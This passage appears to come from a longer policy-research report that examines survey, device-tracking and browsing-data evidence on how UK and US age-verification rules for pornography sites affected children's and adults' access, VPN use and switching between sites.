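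The percentages don't show the limits of these penalties. A ban matters only to children who have an account they want to keep, and many pornography sites can be used without an account. A service can notify parents only if it knows who they are, and doing so would achieve little where a parent had helped the child get round the check.

Internet Matters has some evidence of what children actually did when faced with age checks. In its survey, 53% of children recalled being asked to verify their age in the previous two months. Of these, 34%, or about 18% of all children surveyed, chose not to complete the process. Some thought it was too much effort, and others realised that the content was for older people. This suggests that even a modest obstacle puts off casual users, but the survey can't show how many of them later found the same material elsewhere.

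### How far to trust the answers

All of these figures depend on children admitting to something they know they weren't supposed to do, often with a parent nearby. BMG Research and Internet Matters both questioned the parent first, then had the parent hand the device to the child. Of the 785 children aged 16 and 17 in the BMG Research sample, 217 answered without going through a parent. Comparing them with the other 568 would give some idea of how much a parent's involvement changes the answers, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

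The BMG Research survey suggests that under-reporting is substantial. Early on, 26% of children said they had used a VPN. A later question asked about "settings or tools" that change a child's apparent location, and stressed that nobody else would see the answer. Another 4% of children, who had not mentioned a VPN earlier, then said they had used such tools to get past a check. Some may have changed a region setting, which the later wording also covers, but these children make up around four-tenths of everyone who reported using location tools.

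Ofcom's 5% for VPNs is probably too low for a similar reason. In its survey, 25% of children had used a VPN in the past six months, but 11% of all children had used one and didn't say why, so the 5% comes entirely from the 14% who gave a reason. If the children who gave no reason had the same mix of purposes as those who did, the true figure would be about 9%. It would be higher still if children with something to hide were less likely to give a reason.

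BMG Research and Ofcom both used online surveys, and BMG Research drew its respondents from online panels of people who have agreed to take part in research. Great Britain's Gambling Commission warns that panels of this kind aren't random samples and may not represent all 11- to 17-year-olds. Families who join them might be more at ease online than average, and their children better at evasion. Children may also boast, and some respondents click through without reading. Careless answers could account for a large share of a 5% figure, but a much smaller share of a 39% one.

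The Gambling Commission tried a list experiment, a method that makes it easier to answer honestly. Typically, half the respondents see a list of innocuous statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive one added. Each person reports only how many statements apply, so nobody admits to a specific one, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. The Commission asked children about their peers, and about 13% believed that their peers had used a VPN to reach gambling sites. It warns against reading this as a measure of children's own use. A list experiment about children's own evasion would be well worth running.

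Under-reporting seems the larger problem, at least for VPNs and strong checks, so the 5% figures are better read as minimums than as best estimates.

### Whether children's VPN use rose after July 2025

National counts of VPN app users jumped when the checks began in July 2025, but they don't separate children from adults. Comparing different surveys can't reveal a trend either. Among 11- to 17-year-olds, the VPN Trust Initiative found that 14% had used a VPN in the past 12 months, Ofcom found 25% in the past six months, and BMG Research found 22% in the past three months. A longer period should produce a higher figure, so the differences must come mainly from wording and sampling.

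Two organisations have concluded that children's VPN use did not surge. Internet Matters' *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) reported that 8% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past year, with no statistically significant change over two years. Childnet's *Young peoples use of VPNs* (2025) found that more children had started using a VPN in the latest three months than in any other period, but only 2% more than had started a year earlier.

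The Internet Matters result does not rule out an increase in children's VPN use. With about 1,000 children in each survey, a rise from 6% to 8% would not be statistically significant, even though it would mean a third more users. The 8% figure is also hard to reconcile with the organisation's other survey from the same autumn, in which 7% of children had used a VPN specifically to get round age restrictions in just two months. If both figures were right, nearly every child with a VPN would have been using it for that purpose, yet two-thirds of the users in the first survey gave data protection as a reason. The 8% series probably misses many users, so it could also miss an increase.

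Other evidence points to a rise in VPN use. In October 2025, 4% of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN for the first time in the previous three months, and 3% said their child was using one more often. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who actively used online pornography, the share who had ever used a VPN rose from 78% in September 2025 to 87% in February 2026.

BMG Research asked child VPN users when they had started. Some 29% said 7 to 12 months earlier, which is roughly June to October 2025, and 25% said within the past six months. Another 23% said they had started in the 12 months before that, so the monthly rate of new users had more than doubled. Part of the difference may be faulty memory, and some of the younger children would have been less likely to try a VPN when they were a year younger. Still, the gap is large, and the higher rate continued into 2026.

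Children's VPN use probably rose, perhaps by a few percentage points, but no survey has measured the change well. Ofcom's *Experiences of Age Assurance, Use of VPNs* (2026) includes a second wave of its VPN survey, but the first wave was in March 2026, so the series has no baseline from before the checks. It is even less clear how much of any rise came from children trying to get past age checks. Only 22% of child VPN users in the BMG Research survey gave access to age-restricted sites, apps or games as a reason, while 30% said they wanted to keep their activity private. In the Internet Matters survey, false birth dates were nearly twice as common as VPNs over the same two months.

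## What children's devices recorded in the UK

Tracking software records which sites and apps a device opens, so it doesn't depend on children admitting what they visit. In the winter after the UK's child-safety duties took effect, Ofcom commissioned a study that tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14. Few visited pornography sites, but about half of those who did reached at least one with no age check.

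### What the law requires

The Online Safety Act treats anyone under 18 as a child. Since January 2025 it has required services that publish their own pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. Since July 2025 a similar duty has applied to services where users share material with each other. They must use the same standard of age assurance if their rules allow pornography or harmful material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Search engines have a weaker duty to minimise children's exposure, and they don't have to check ages.

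Ofcom recommends that pornography sites use a front gate, which shows nothing until the visitor has passed an age check. Some sites show blurred pictures first (a blur gate). Others show clear pictures that are supposed to be non-pornographic (an image gate), and a few have let a video start before interrupting it.

### How the tracking worked

Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) recorded each child's online activity for 28 consecutive days between October 2025 and March 2026. Recruiters approached parents, and both parent and child gave consent before monitoring software was installed on the child's phone, tablet or computer. The study counted any site open for at least a second as a visit, even if the child saw only a request for proof of age.

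In the 28 days, 54 children (8%) visited a pornography service. The share was 5% among 8- and 9-year-olds, 7% among 10- to 12-year-olds and 13% among 13- and 14-year-olds. Ofcom also gives figures of 20% for boys and 6% for girls. These average 13%, which is too high for the whole panel but matches the share for 13- and 14-year-olds, so they probably describe that age group.

The 54 children opened a total of 257 pornography services. Of these, 118 had age checks, 18 blocked British visitors and 121 had neither restriction. About half of the children visited only services with checks. The other 26 reached at least one unchecked service, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw pornography there. Roughly three-quarters of those 26 had also visited a service with a check.

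### What short visits can show

About 65% of visits lasted less than ten seconds, and another 22% lasted between 10 and 30 seconds. Ofcom takes this to mean that many children met a check, gave up and tried another site. That probably happened often, but visits to sites without checks were just as short.

| What the visitor met | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |
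| Front gate | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| Blur gate | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| Image gate | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |

A short visit does not necessarily mean that a check stopped the child, because many visits to sites without checks were also short. On the two most popular unchecked sites, 58% and 75% of visits lasted less than ten seconds. Advertising may explain some of these short visits, since some pornography sites open in pop-up windows that the child didn't ask for. Children may also leave a site quickly because they don't like what they find.

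The longer visits to sites with image gates are easier to explain. A child can browse the pictures for a while before reaching the check, so the extra time doesn't show that anyone got past it.

Pornhub's figures are harder to interpret. It had a front gate, but 15% of children's visits, only about ten, lasted more than two minutes, the highest share among the most visited services. Some of these visits may have come after February 2026, when Pornhub added non-pornographic material to its landing page, and in others the child may have left the page open. The tracker couldn't record whether a child passed a check, so some may have.

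### Five children tracked before and after

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2025) reported on an earlier phase of the tracking, before Pornhub had age checks. Ofcom changed its recruitment and data checks between the phases and advises against comparing the two panels. But five children took part in both phases and visited pornography services in both.

The five children's visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, and only one child opened it more than once in the second phase. Four of the five visited more pornography services than before.

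One of them, a 14-year-old boy, had used only Pornhub in the first phase, for 26 minutes. In the second phase he spent about an hour across 25 services, including 25 minutes on a single service with no check. He may have spent much of the remaining time looking for a site that would let him in. He appears to have moved his viewing to other sites and spent longer on it, although the check would look successful if judged only by his visits to Pornhub.

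The tracker recorded another 14-year-old boy's searches during one evening. He looked for a way past face checks, then for pornography, and moved between Google and a series of sites for about 25 minutes. Ofcom counts 21 sites in its tracking study and 15 in its report on age assurance. He soon found sites without checks but kept looking, so he wasn't just after the first site that would let him in.

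Five children are far too few to estimate how much use moves to other sites. They are also a biased group, because Ofcom picked out children who visited pornography services in both phases, which excluded any child who used Pornhub in the first phase and then gave up pornography. The five were also older by the second phase, and older children in the panel visited these services more.

### How a few children dominate the totals

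Most of the 54 children spent little time on pornography services, with a median of 10 minutes in the month, and 3% of the whole panel visited on only one day. But seven children each visited 28 or more services, and a tenth of the visitors, or about five children, accounted for 78% of the total time spent.

Ofcom left one child out of most of its totals because that child accounted for more than half of all the time spent. The child made 1,441 visits to seven sites offering drawn or animated pornography, on 23 of the 28 days. None of the seven had an age check, and the child visited no other pornography sites. Ofcom gives the child's total as almost 16 hours, but it also gives an average of 1 hour 23 minutes a day over 23 days, which makes about 32 hours. The higher figure fits better with the child accounting for more than half of the total.

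Leaving this child out is reasonable when describing a typical visitor, but it greatly changes the estimate of coverage. Including the child raises unchecked sites' share of the time spent on pornography services from about a quarter to between a half and two-thirds, depending on which of Ofcom's totals is right. This is a case of non-enforcement, because the sites didn't apply the check the law requires and nothing in the record suggests that the child had to get round anything.

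A panel of 701 will contain only a few children like this, and perhaps none. Its estimate of how many children visit pornography sites is therefore much more precise than its estimate of how many hours they spend there. If the panel were a simple random sample, the 8% figure would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

### What the tracker missed

The most serious gap in the data occurs when a child turns on a VPN on an iPhone. The tracker itself works as a VPN, and an iPhone switches it off when the user turns on another one. The tracker then records nothing until someone turns it back on. iPhone users made up 38% of the children who visited pornography services, so the study may have missed some of the circumvention it would be most useful to measure.

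The children also knew that software was recording their activity. Ofcom acknowledges that this can change behaviour, although the effect may fade as children forget about the software. Families who object to monitoring would not have joined, and teenagers with something to hide had a reason to refuse.

Children who did join the study could still use devices it did not track. It tracked 787 devices for 701 children, so most children had only one under observation. It left out games consoles, Chromebooks and Amazon's Fire tablets, and it could not record what a child did on a friend's phone. Its figures also did not cover pornography that children saw on social media or in private messages.

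To avoid counting parents' browsing, researchers checked any child's device that made more than 3% of its visits to sites adults were likely to use. They removed the device if the parent confirmed that the activity wasn't the child's. This was sensible for shared devices, but it relied on parents knowing the answer and giving it honestly. Children who visited many of these sites would have been more likely to trigger the check, so mistakes would probably lower the figures.

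Ofcom classified most sites by whether they had a check in May 2026, at least two months after the tracking ended. Some sites it counted as having a check may not have had one when the children visited, and others may have dropped theirs after the visits.

Most of these gaps would make the study undercount visits, so the 8% is best read as a minimum for this age group. The figure excludes 15- to 17-year-olds, who probably use these services more.

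### Why so many sites remain unchecked

Ofcom published its statutory report on age assurance in July 2026, on the same day as the pornography findings. By June, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK had age checks, compared with 41 in August 2025. That number had been falling since January as services without checks became more popular, and the gap between large and small services remained wide.

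Losing visitors seems to be a bigger obstacle than the price of the checks, at least for the services that supplied figures. The median cost they reported was about 6p per check, although respondents to Ofcom's consultation warned that smaller sites could struggle. Free sites that rely on advertising need large audiences, and a site that adds a check can lose visitors to competitors that haven't.

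Enforcement can weaken that incentive. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had since added age checks or blocked British visitors. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and the site introduced checks. Enforcement seems to work on the sites Ofcom reaches, but Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services.

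Pornhub stopped accepting new British users in February 2026. *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in May that the site would again admit unregistered users if Apple had verified their age on the device. On 23 September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026) reported that Ofcom was concerned Aylo might not have tested the new process enough before launching it. The tracking study ended before the new process began, so the fall in the five children's visits to Pornhub doesn't measure how well that process works.

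### How search engines lead to open sites

Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% arrived from a search engine at least once. Search engines accounted for about 30% of all routes to these services. Ofcom takes this as evidence that these children meant to find pornography.

Ofcom then ran its own searches, imitating a user who wasn't logged in. In May 2026, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. At least one such site appeared in 90% of the searches. Bing's figures a month later were 54% and 98%, though Ofcom used different methods for the two search engines and warns against comparing their results.

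Searches for ways to avoid age checks also turned up sites without them, in 78% of cases on Google and 83% on Bing. Someone could therefore avoid a check without a technical trick. Both search engines apply stronger filters when they infer that a user is a child, so a logged-in child might see fewer of these results. The tracker didn't record whether those filters were on.

### National traffic and VPN apps

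National traffic figures cover far more people. Ofcom used estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, for about 21,000 adult services. Total daily visitors to these services fell by roughly a third after the checks began.

For a smaller group of 58 pornography services, Ofcom knew which had introduced checks in July 2025 and which never had. Average traffic to the checked services fell sharply, while traffic to the unchecked ones stayed broadly stable. Ten of the 17 unchecked services gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Some use clearly moved to unchecked services, but total traffic fell by a third, so not everyone who left a checked site went to another adult site.

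That doesn't mean pornography use fell by a third. Similarweb misses people who had already connected to a VPN when they started browsing. It also counts a person once for every site they visit in a day. An adult who used to visit three sites and now proves their age to only one would register as two fewer visitors, however long they spend on that site. A child who tries 21 sites in an evening would be counted as 21 visitors.

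VPN use rose at the same time. Ofcom's earlier data, from another supplier, showed the number of people using VPN apps jumping and then falling. Its July 2026 report replaced those figures with Similarweb estimates, which show daily users rising from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million and not returning to the old level. A brief spike would suggest that many people had tried a VPN out of curiosity, whereas a lasting rise suggests that they found a continuing use for it.

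Similarweb's estimates don't include users' ages, so most of the fall in traffic and most of the rise in VPN use could have come from adults. The estimates also don't show what people used the VPNs for.

### Dating apps and social media

Older teenagers' use of dating apps gives a more direct comparison. Ipsos, a research company, also tracks the devices of a panel of people aged 15 and over. In December 2025, 12% of its 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most used dating apps, the same share as in May, before the duties took effect. Average time per visitor in December ranged from one to four hours across the three apps, long enough to suggest that some of them were getting into the apps.

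All four dating services in Ofcom's sample set a minimum age of 18 and used facial age estimation to enforce it. They had no challenge age at the time, so a 17-year-old who looked slightly older could pass. Fewer than 0.04% of users who completed a check were later flagged as under 18. The Ipsos figures make it more likely that the services rarely noticed the children who got in than that hardly any did.

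The Ipsos sample was small, with 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December. Twelve percent of 118 is about 14 people. A real change of as much as seven percentage points could have gone undetected, so the data show no sign of a fall but can't rule one out.

Ofcom had already found that social media services using age inference might be missing many of their child users. Two of the four services said they restrict sensitive material for anyone who isn't logged in, which would protect some of the children their systems failed to identify. Ofcom still told services to replace age inference or add a stronger method, unless they could show with reliable evidence that their existing method was highly effective.

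Children's own reports show little improvement so far. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% in November and December that year. The share who had come across something inappropriate that upset or scared them fell from 29% to 24%. These figures depend on moderation and recommendation systems as well as age checks, so they can't show whether the checks failed.

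Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, covered a longer period. It found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

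## How browsing changed under US age verification laws

The UK's duties applied across the whole country at once, so nobody can say exactly what British browsing would have looked like without them. American states passed similar laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without one. The most detailed of these comparisons found that time on Pornhub fell by about half in the affected states, but time on all adult sites together fell by only about 8%.

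### What the laws require and how sites responded

Louisiana's law, the first of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2023. It covers sites where more than a third of the content is harmful to minors, and most later laws use a similar threshold. These laws therefore usually don't cover social media platforms that carry some pornography. Covered sites must check that visitors are at least 18, and a tick box isn't enough. Common methods are a government identity document, credit card details and facial age estimation. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 16 states whose laws name government ID.

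By the end of 2025, 25 states had age verification laws in force. The adult industry's trade body challenged the Texas law, but the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in June 2025. The count had reached 27 by November 2026, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*.

Pornhub, the most visited adult site, blocked access in 23 of the 25 states that Brown and colleagues list. The block applies to adults as well as minors, though a VPN can get around it. Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law does not require it to act. Some other sites introduced age checks. XVideos and XNXX, the second and third most visited adult sites, made no changes. The same Czech company owns both, and a state may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign business. Florida has since sued both sites.

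Most adult sites seem to have ignored the laws. For Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, researchers used connections in Texas and Georgia to visit the million most popular websites in August 2025 and looked for 30 known age-check products. They detected one on fewer than 15% of the sites that label themselves as adult. The true share could be higher, because their software could have missed a check that appears only at login. But sites that restricted access accounted for about half of the hours of use that Brown and colleagues recorded on the 25 largest sites.

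### How the comparison works

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that a policy affected with the change over the same period in places that it did not:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before).

In an invented example, weekly time on adult sites falls from 6 minutes to 5 in a state that loses Pornhub, and from 7 minutes to 6.6 in states that keep it. The estimated effect of losing Pornhub is the difference between the 1-minute fall and the 0.4-minute fall, which is a fall of 0.6 minutes. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers cannot test that assumption directly, but they can check whether time on adult sites was changing by similar amounts in both groups beforehand.

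Brown and colleagues applied this method to browsing records from Comscore, a company that gives people rewards, often free software, for letting it track their devices. The records cover 554,866 computers, phones and tablets between January 2022 and December 2024, though not every device was tracked for the whole period. They show which sites each device opened and for how long. The researchers capped the length of the longest visits so that a page left open overnight would not distort the averages.

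Comscore knows where its panel members live, so these records still count Texans as Texans when they use a VPN.

Fifteen states lost unrestricted access to Pornhub early enough to be included in the study. For each one, the researchers followed devices from 16 weeks before the change to 8 weeks after it, and compared them with devices in states where Pornhub remained open throughout. They then combined the 15 comparisons. Separate comparisons matter because a state that had already lost unrestricted access would be a poor benchmark for one that lost it later.

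They counted from the date Pornhub blocked users in a state, not the date the state's law took effect. The two dates were usually a few days apart, but in Texas the law took effect in September 2023 and Pornhub didn't leave until March 2024, after the state's attorney general had sued Pornhub's owner.

### Time on Pornhub and on its rivals

In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was 54% lower than it would otherwise have been, while time on XVideos was about 33% higher and time on XNXX about 20% higher. Total time across more than 200,000 adult sites fell by 8%, or half a minute per device per week from an average of 6.3 minutes. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 11% for that drop.

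The estimate of the fall may be slightly too high. Before the blocks, time on adult sites had been rising a little in the affected states relative to the others. That rise was not statistically significant, but it was about a quarter of the size of the later fall. The fall would be nearer 6% if measured against the earlier weeks instead.

Users had readily switched between these sites before. *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, by Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that when Pornhub removed all its unverified videos, about 80% of its library, its traffic fell by 41% within a month and much of the lost traffic went to competitors. The block had a similar effect on Pornhub's traffic.

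The overall reduction was only about 3% in the first month and larger in the second. This is partly because the first month includes the week of the block, when Pornhub was usually still open for some of the time. There is no sign that the effect faded within two months, but these results don't establish whether it lasted longer. Research on The Pirate Bay suggests that six months would be a more demanding test.

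### What happened to 100 hours

To distinguish the ways people kept using adult sites, Brown and colleagues looked at the 25 most used, which accounted for about three-quarters of the time spent on such sites. They classed a site as compliant if it restricted access in any way in states with these laws. The table gives minutes per device per week. The changes for the two "other" groups were calculated from the published totals.

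| Sites | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other compliant sites | 0.99 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| XVideos | 0.97 | +0.32 | 1.28 |
| XNXX | 0.78 | +0.16 | 0.94 |
| Other non-compliant sites | 0.54 | +0.02 | 0.56 |
| All 25 | 4.68 | −0.49 | 4.19 |

Before the blocks, 2.29 of the 4.68 minutes spent on the 25 sites (49%) were on sites that ignored the laws, so the blocks never covered that use. Of the other 2.39 minutes, 1.41 (about 30% of the total) stayed on compliant sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. Another 0.49 minutes (about 10%) moved to non-compliant sites, and 0.49 (about 10%) disappeared from the 25 sites altogether.

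In the terms of the accounting formula, coverage *c* is 2.39/4.68, or 51%. Within the covered use, *v* is 1.41/2.39, or 59%, while *s* and *q* are each 0.49/2.39, or just over 20%. The total reduction is therefore

*c* × *q* = 0.51 × 0.205 ≈ 10%.

Time spent on the top 25 adult sites fell by slightly more than the 8% recorded for all adult sites. The researchers found no sign that users had moved from the top 25 to smaller sites.

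Low coverage limited the effect as much as anything users did. If XVideos and XNXX had also restricted access, coverage of the top 25 would have been about 88%, and with *q* unchanged the total reduction would have been about 18%. The reduction might have been larger, since almost all the browsing time that shifted to other sites went to those two. But if users had lost access to all three sites, more of them might have turned to VPNs, or to small sites that few had needed before.

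"Stopped" here means only that Comscore no longer recorded the time on sites it classes as adult. It doesn't class Reddit, TikTok or OnlyFans as adult sites, although all three carry some adult content. Brown and colleagues estimated small increases in time on TikTok and Reddit but not on X. The combined change on TikTok, Reddit and X was less than half the drop in time on adult sites. These estimates are imprecise and don't show what people were looking at, so some of the 10 hours may still have moved to adult content elsewhere.

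### The break-even ratio

The laws reduced total harm only if an hour on the sites people moved to was less than 1 + *q*/*s* times as harmful as an hour on the sites they left, where *q* is the browsing time people gave up and *s* is the time they moved to other sites. Here *q* and *s* are equal, so the break-even ratio is 2. At a ratio of 1.5, total harm on the 25 sites would have fallen by about 5%. At a ratio of 3, it would have risen by about 10%, even though people spent less time on these sites.

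The break-even ratio is uncertain. If the amount of time that moved was as estimated, the ratio would be about 1.6 if the fall in total time was at the low end of its margin, and about 2.4 if it was at the high end. If half of the time that apparently stopped had actually gone to pornography on social media, the ratio would be about 1.3.

The warnings about worse material elsewhere mostly concern obscure sites. In this study, browsing time moved mostly to XVideos and XNXX, two large sites that many of the same people were probably already using. That makes a ratio above 2 less likely for this panel, though both sites may still moderate content less strictly than Pornhub.

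A small change in the harm of circumvented use could matter more, because three times as many hours continued on compliant sites as moved elsewhere. If those hours became 20% more harmful, the break-even ratio would drop from 2 to 1.4. If they became a third more harmful, the laws would do no good even if the rival sites were no worse than Pornhub. Free VPNs that carry malware or sell their users' data could cause such an increase, though the laws address a different kind of harm.

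### How much of the remaining use went through VPNs

The 30-hour figure is the weakest part of the decomposition because Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues infer VPN use from the time people in blocked states still spent on sites that had supposedly shut them out.

For Pornhub the inference is reasonable, though the figure is probably a little high. A visitor who reaches the page announcing the block still registers some time on the site. The estimated fall in time on Pornhub grew from 41% in the first month to 54% in the second. The partial first week explains some of that growth, and fewer visits to the announcement page as people learned about the block may explain some too, although the researchers say they saw no such trend. Comscore's market areas also cross state lines, so the study counted some devices in other states as blocked. When the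 researchers kept only areas with more than 80% of their population in one state, the fall on Pornhub rose to 60%.

The compliant sites other than Pornhub are a bigger problem for the VPN estimate. They account for 0.77 of the 1.41 minutes of supposed VPN use, more than half, and time on them fell by only about 22%. Some of these sites check ages, so an adult who shows identification and keeps watching is counted as having circumvented the law. Brown and colleagues think this is unimportant because Pornhub had "the vast majority" of time on compliant sites, but its share was 59%. Some sites may also have introduced their restrictions after the study period. The researchers first looked for news reports from the time, then checked whether each site was accessible in May 2026, well over a year after the browsing records end.

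If all the remaining time on those other sites was legitimate or unrestricted, VPN use would account for about 14 of the 100 hours instead of 30. The other main results would stay the same, with a total reduction of 10% and a break-even ratio of 2, because the same number of hours would have moved and stopped.

In a survey by All About Cookies, a consumer privacy website, switching sites was more common than using a VPN, the reverse of the order in the Comscore figures. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of Americans who had been asked to verify their age online had found a way round, with 45% switching to a less regulated site and 22% using a VPN. The two results are compatible because the survey counts people and the Comscore figures count hours. The survey also covers age checks of every kind, many of which a user can avoid by going to another site.

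Utah has tried to prevent VPN workarounds with a law aimed at companies that let residents get around its age checks. A federal judge temporarily blocked part of that law, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. Utah has begun enforcing the age checks while the VPN provisions remain on hold, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*.

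### What the panel leaves out

Comscore doesn't record private browsing, which many people presumably use for adult sites. This would not bias the comparison if private browsing stayed the same in both groups of states. But if publicity around the laws made people more cautious, some would have switched to private windows, and the data would look as if they had stopped viewing. Brown and colleagues checked whether people in affected states had begun to use DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed as private, and found no increase. This is only weak evidence against a switch to private browsing, because DuckDuckGo use is only loosely related to it.

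Computers make up 87% of the devices in the panel, whereas Pornhub says about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The imbalance is less serious than it sounds, because phones and tablets still account for more than half of the panel's recorded time on adult sites. They averaged 18.8 minutes a week on those sites, compared with 2.3 for computers.

A small group of devices accounts for most of the time spent on adult sites, as a few children did in Ofcom's tracking study. About two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site. Among those that did, the heaviest third, under 12% of the panel, account for about 95% of the time. The 8% fall therefore mostly reflects how heavy users responded.

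### Why search data exaggerate the effect

Other researchers have studied the same laws using Google Trends, which covers every state. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found that searches for Pornhub fell by 51% over the three months after a law took effect. Searches for XVideos rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

The researchers estimated the laws' effects using a method called synthetic control. In the simplest version, they built a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier searches followed the same path as the affected state's, then used it to estimate what would have happened there without the law. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the analysis in many other reasonable ways, for 3,200 estimates in all. About 98% of the results for Pornhub and XVideos were in the expected direction. The exceptions all came from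 versions that counted from the day a law passed, not the day it took effect, as one would expect if people were responding to the loss of access rather than the news.

The direction of these changes is therefore well established, but their size is harder to interpret. The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub outweighs the 48% rise for XVideos because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If there were initially 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, they would change to 147 and 148, and the total would fall from 400 to 295. That is a 26% reduction, much larger than the fall in viewing time.

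| Measured change | Searches (Lang and colleagues) | Time (Brown and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −54% |
| XVideos | +48% | +33% |
| Both together | −26% | −19% |
| Both plus XNXX | not measured | −9% |
| All adult sites | not measured | −8% |

Pornhub had three times as many searches as XVideos but only about one and a half times the viewing time, so search data give Pornhub's losses too much weight. Leaving out XNXX makes an even larger difference. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), the preprint of the search study, puts the combined share of Pornhub and XVideos at only about 40% of the market.

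VPNs distort the search figures further. Google assigns a search to a state by the user's internet connection, so someone in Utah who turns on a VPN and then searches for Pornhub no longer counts as searching from Utah. In the search data, that person looks the same as someone who gave up on the site. The two figures for Pornhub, 51% and 54%, are probably close partly by coincidence.

People also search for a site when they need to find it, not every time they visit, so someone whose usual site has disappeared may search for a rival once and bookmark it. Lang and colleagues found that, worldwide, searches for the two sites closely track their traffic, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but this relationship may not hold within one state after a block.

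In Texas, searches for VPNs quadrupled within hours of Pornhub's announcement and had eased slightly by the next morning, according to a CNN analysis carried by KRDO. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, found that VPN searches rose by about 47% in the week of a block and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. People may have kept using VPNs after searches declined, since a person needs to find and install one only once. Ford also found that searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and were still about 25% higher at the end of the study period.

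Website traffic data avoid some of these problems. In a 2026 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues compared visits to 24 popular adult sites in five affected states and ten others. According to Brown and colleagues, they found that users moved from compliant to non-compliant sites and that total visits fell. Like the UK traffic estimates, however, these figures don't measure time spent on the sites, and they may miss people who use VPNs.

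### Blocks compared with age checks

Fourteen of the 15 states in the Comscore study lost all access to Pornhub. Adults there could not get in by proving their age, so the results mostly measure the effect of a block. An age check could in principle keep more adults on the site and would give them less reason to use a VPN.

Louisiana is the only state where Pornhub introduced an age check, and the system is unusually private because it tells the site only that the visitor is over 18. Lang and colleagues found that searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points there on Google's 100-point scale, compared with 34 points across all the affected states. Searches for XVideos rose by 24 points in Louisiana. VPN searches rose by at most 5 points, which could have been chance, compared with 13 points across all the states. The check seems to have put off about as many people as a block, with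 fewer of them looking for VPNs. The comparison is rough, though, because it relies on one state and Google scales each state's figures to that state's own peak.

An experiment supports the idea that many adults give up when asked for identification. Lin, Zhang and colleagues offered 1,635 people access to R-rated material behind different kinds of age check (*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*). When the check was a tick box, 99% completed it, but only 23% to 27% did when it required government ID. Participants had little to lose by declining, and people may try harder to reach material they went looking for. Still, a law that relies on ID checks may turn away most adult visitors along with minors.

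An effective age check shuts out a teenager without identification, just as a statewide block does. Responses to statewide blocks may therefore better predict how minors would respond to strict checks than how adults would. The main difference is that a teenager can borrow an adult's document or face to pass a check, but not to get around a statewide block.

### What the results imply for teenagers

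No study of these laws has measured minors directly. The Comscore panel consists of adults, and search and site traffic data don't include users' ages. A change in teenagers' use would also be hard to detect in the totals. Ford estimates that adults who view pornography outnumber 13- to 17-year-olds who seek it out by about 25 to 1. If the two groups spent similar amounts of time on it per person, total use would fall by only about 4% when all of those teenagers stopped, so a fall of 8% is compatible with almost any response from minors.

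Ford also argues from the ratio of adults to minors that the laws probably do more harm than good. If a deterred adult loses as much as a deterred minor gains, a law must deter minors at 25 times the adult rate for its benefits to equal its harms. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the gain and the loss are equal. If protecting a minor is worth five times what an adult loses, the required rate falls to five times the adult rate.

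Brown and colleagues found two pieces of indirect evidence about minors, which point in opposite directions. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their use of adult sites less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws would affect them less than average. But time on adult sites fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without them. Children sometimes browse on the family computer, so this could mean that minors cut back more than adults.

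Both differences are only modestly significant (*p* = 0.045 and *p* = 0.026), and the researchers compared many subgroups, so one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. The second could also arise because parents are more reluctant than other adults to install a VPN or visit an unfamiliar site on a computer their children use. Young adults seem the closer match for a determined 16-year-old with a phone, while results from family computers may be more informative about younger children who come across a site casually. The estimated fall in total time was 15% or less in every subgroup the researchers examined.

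## Before-and-after studies of Australia's under-16 account ban

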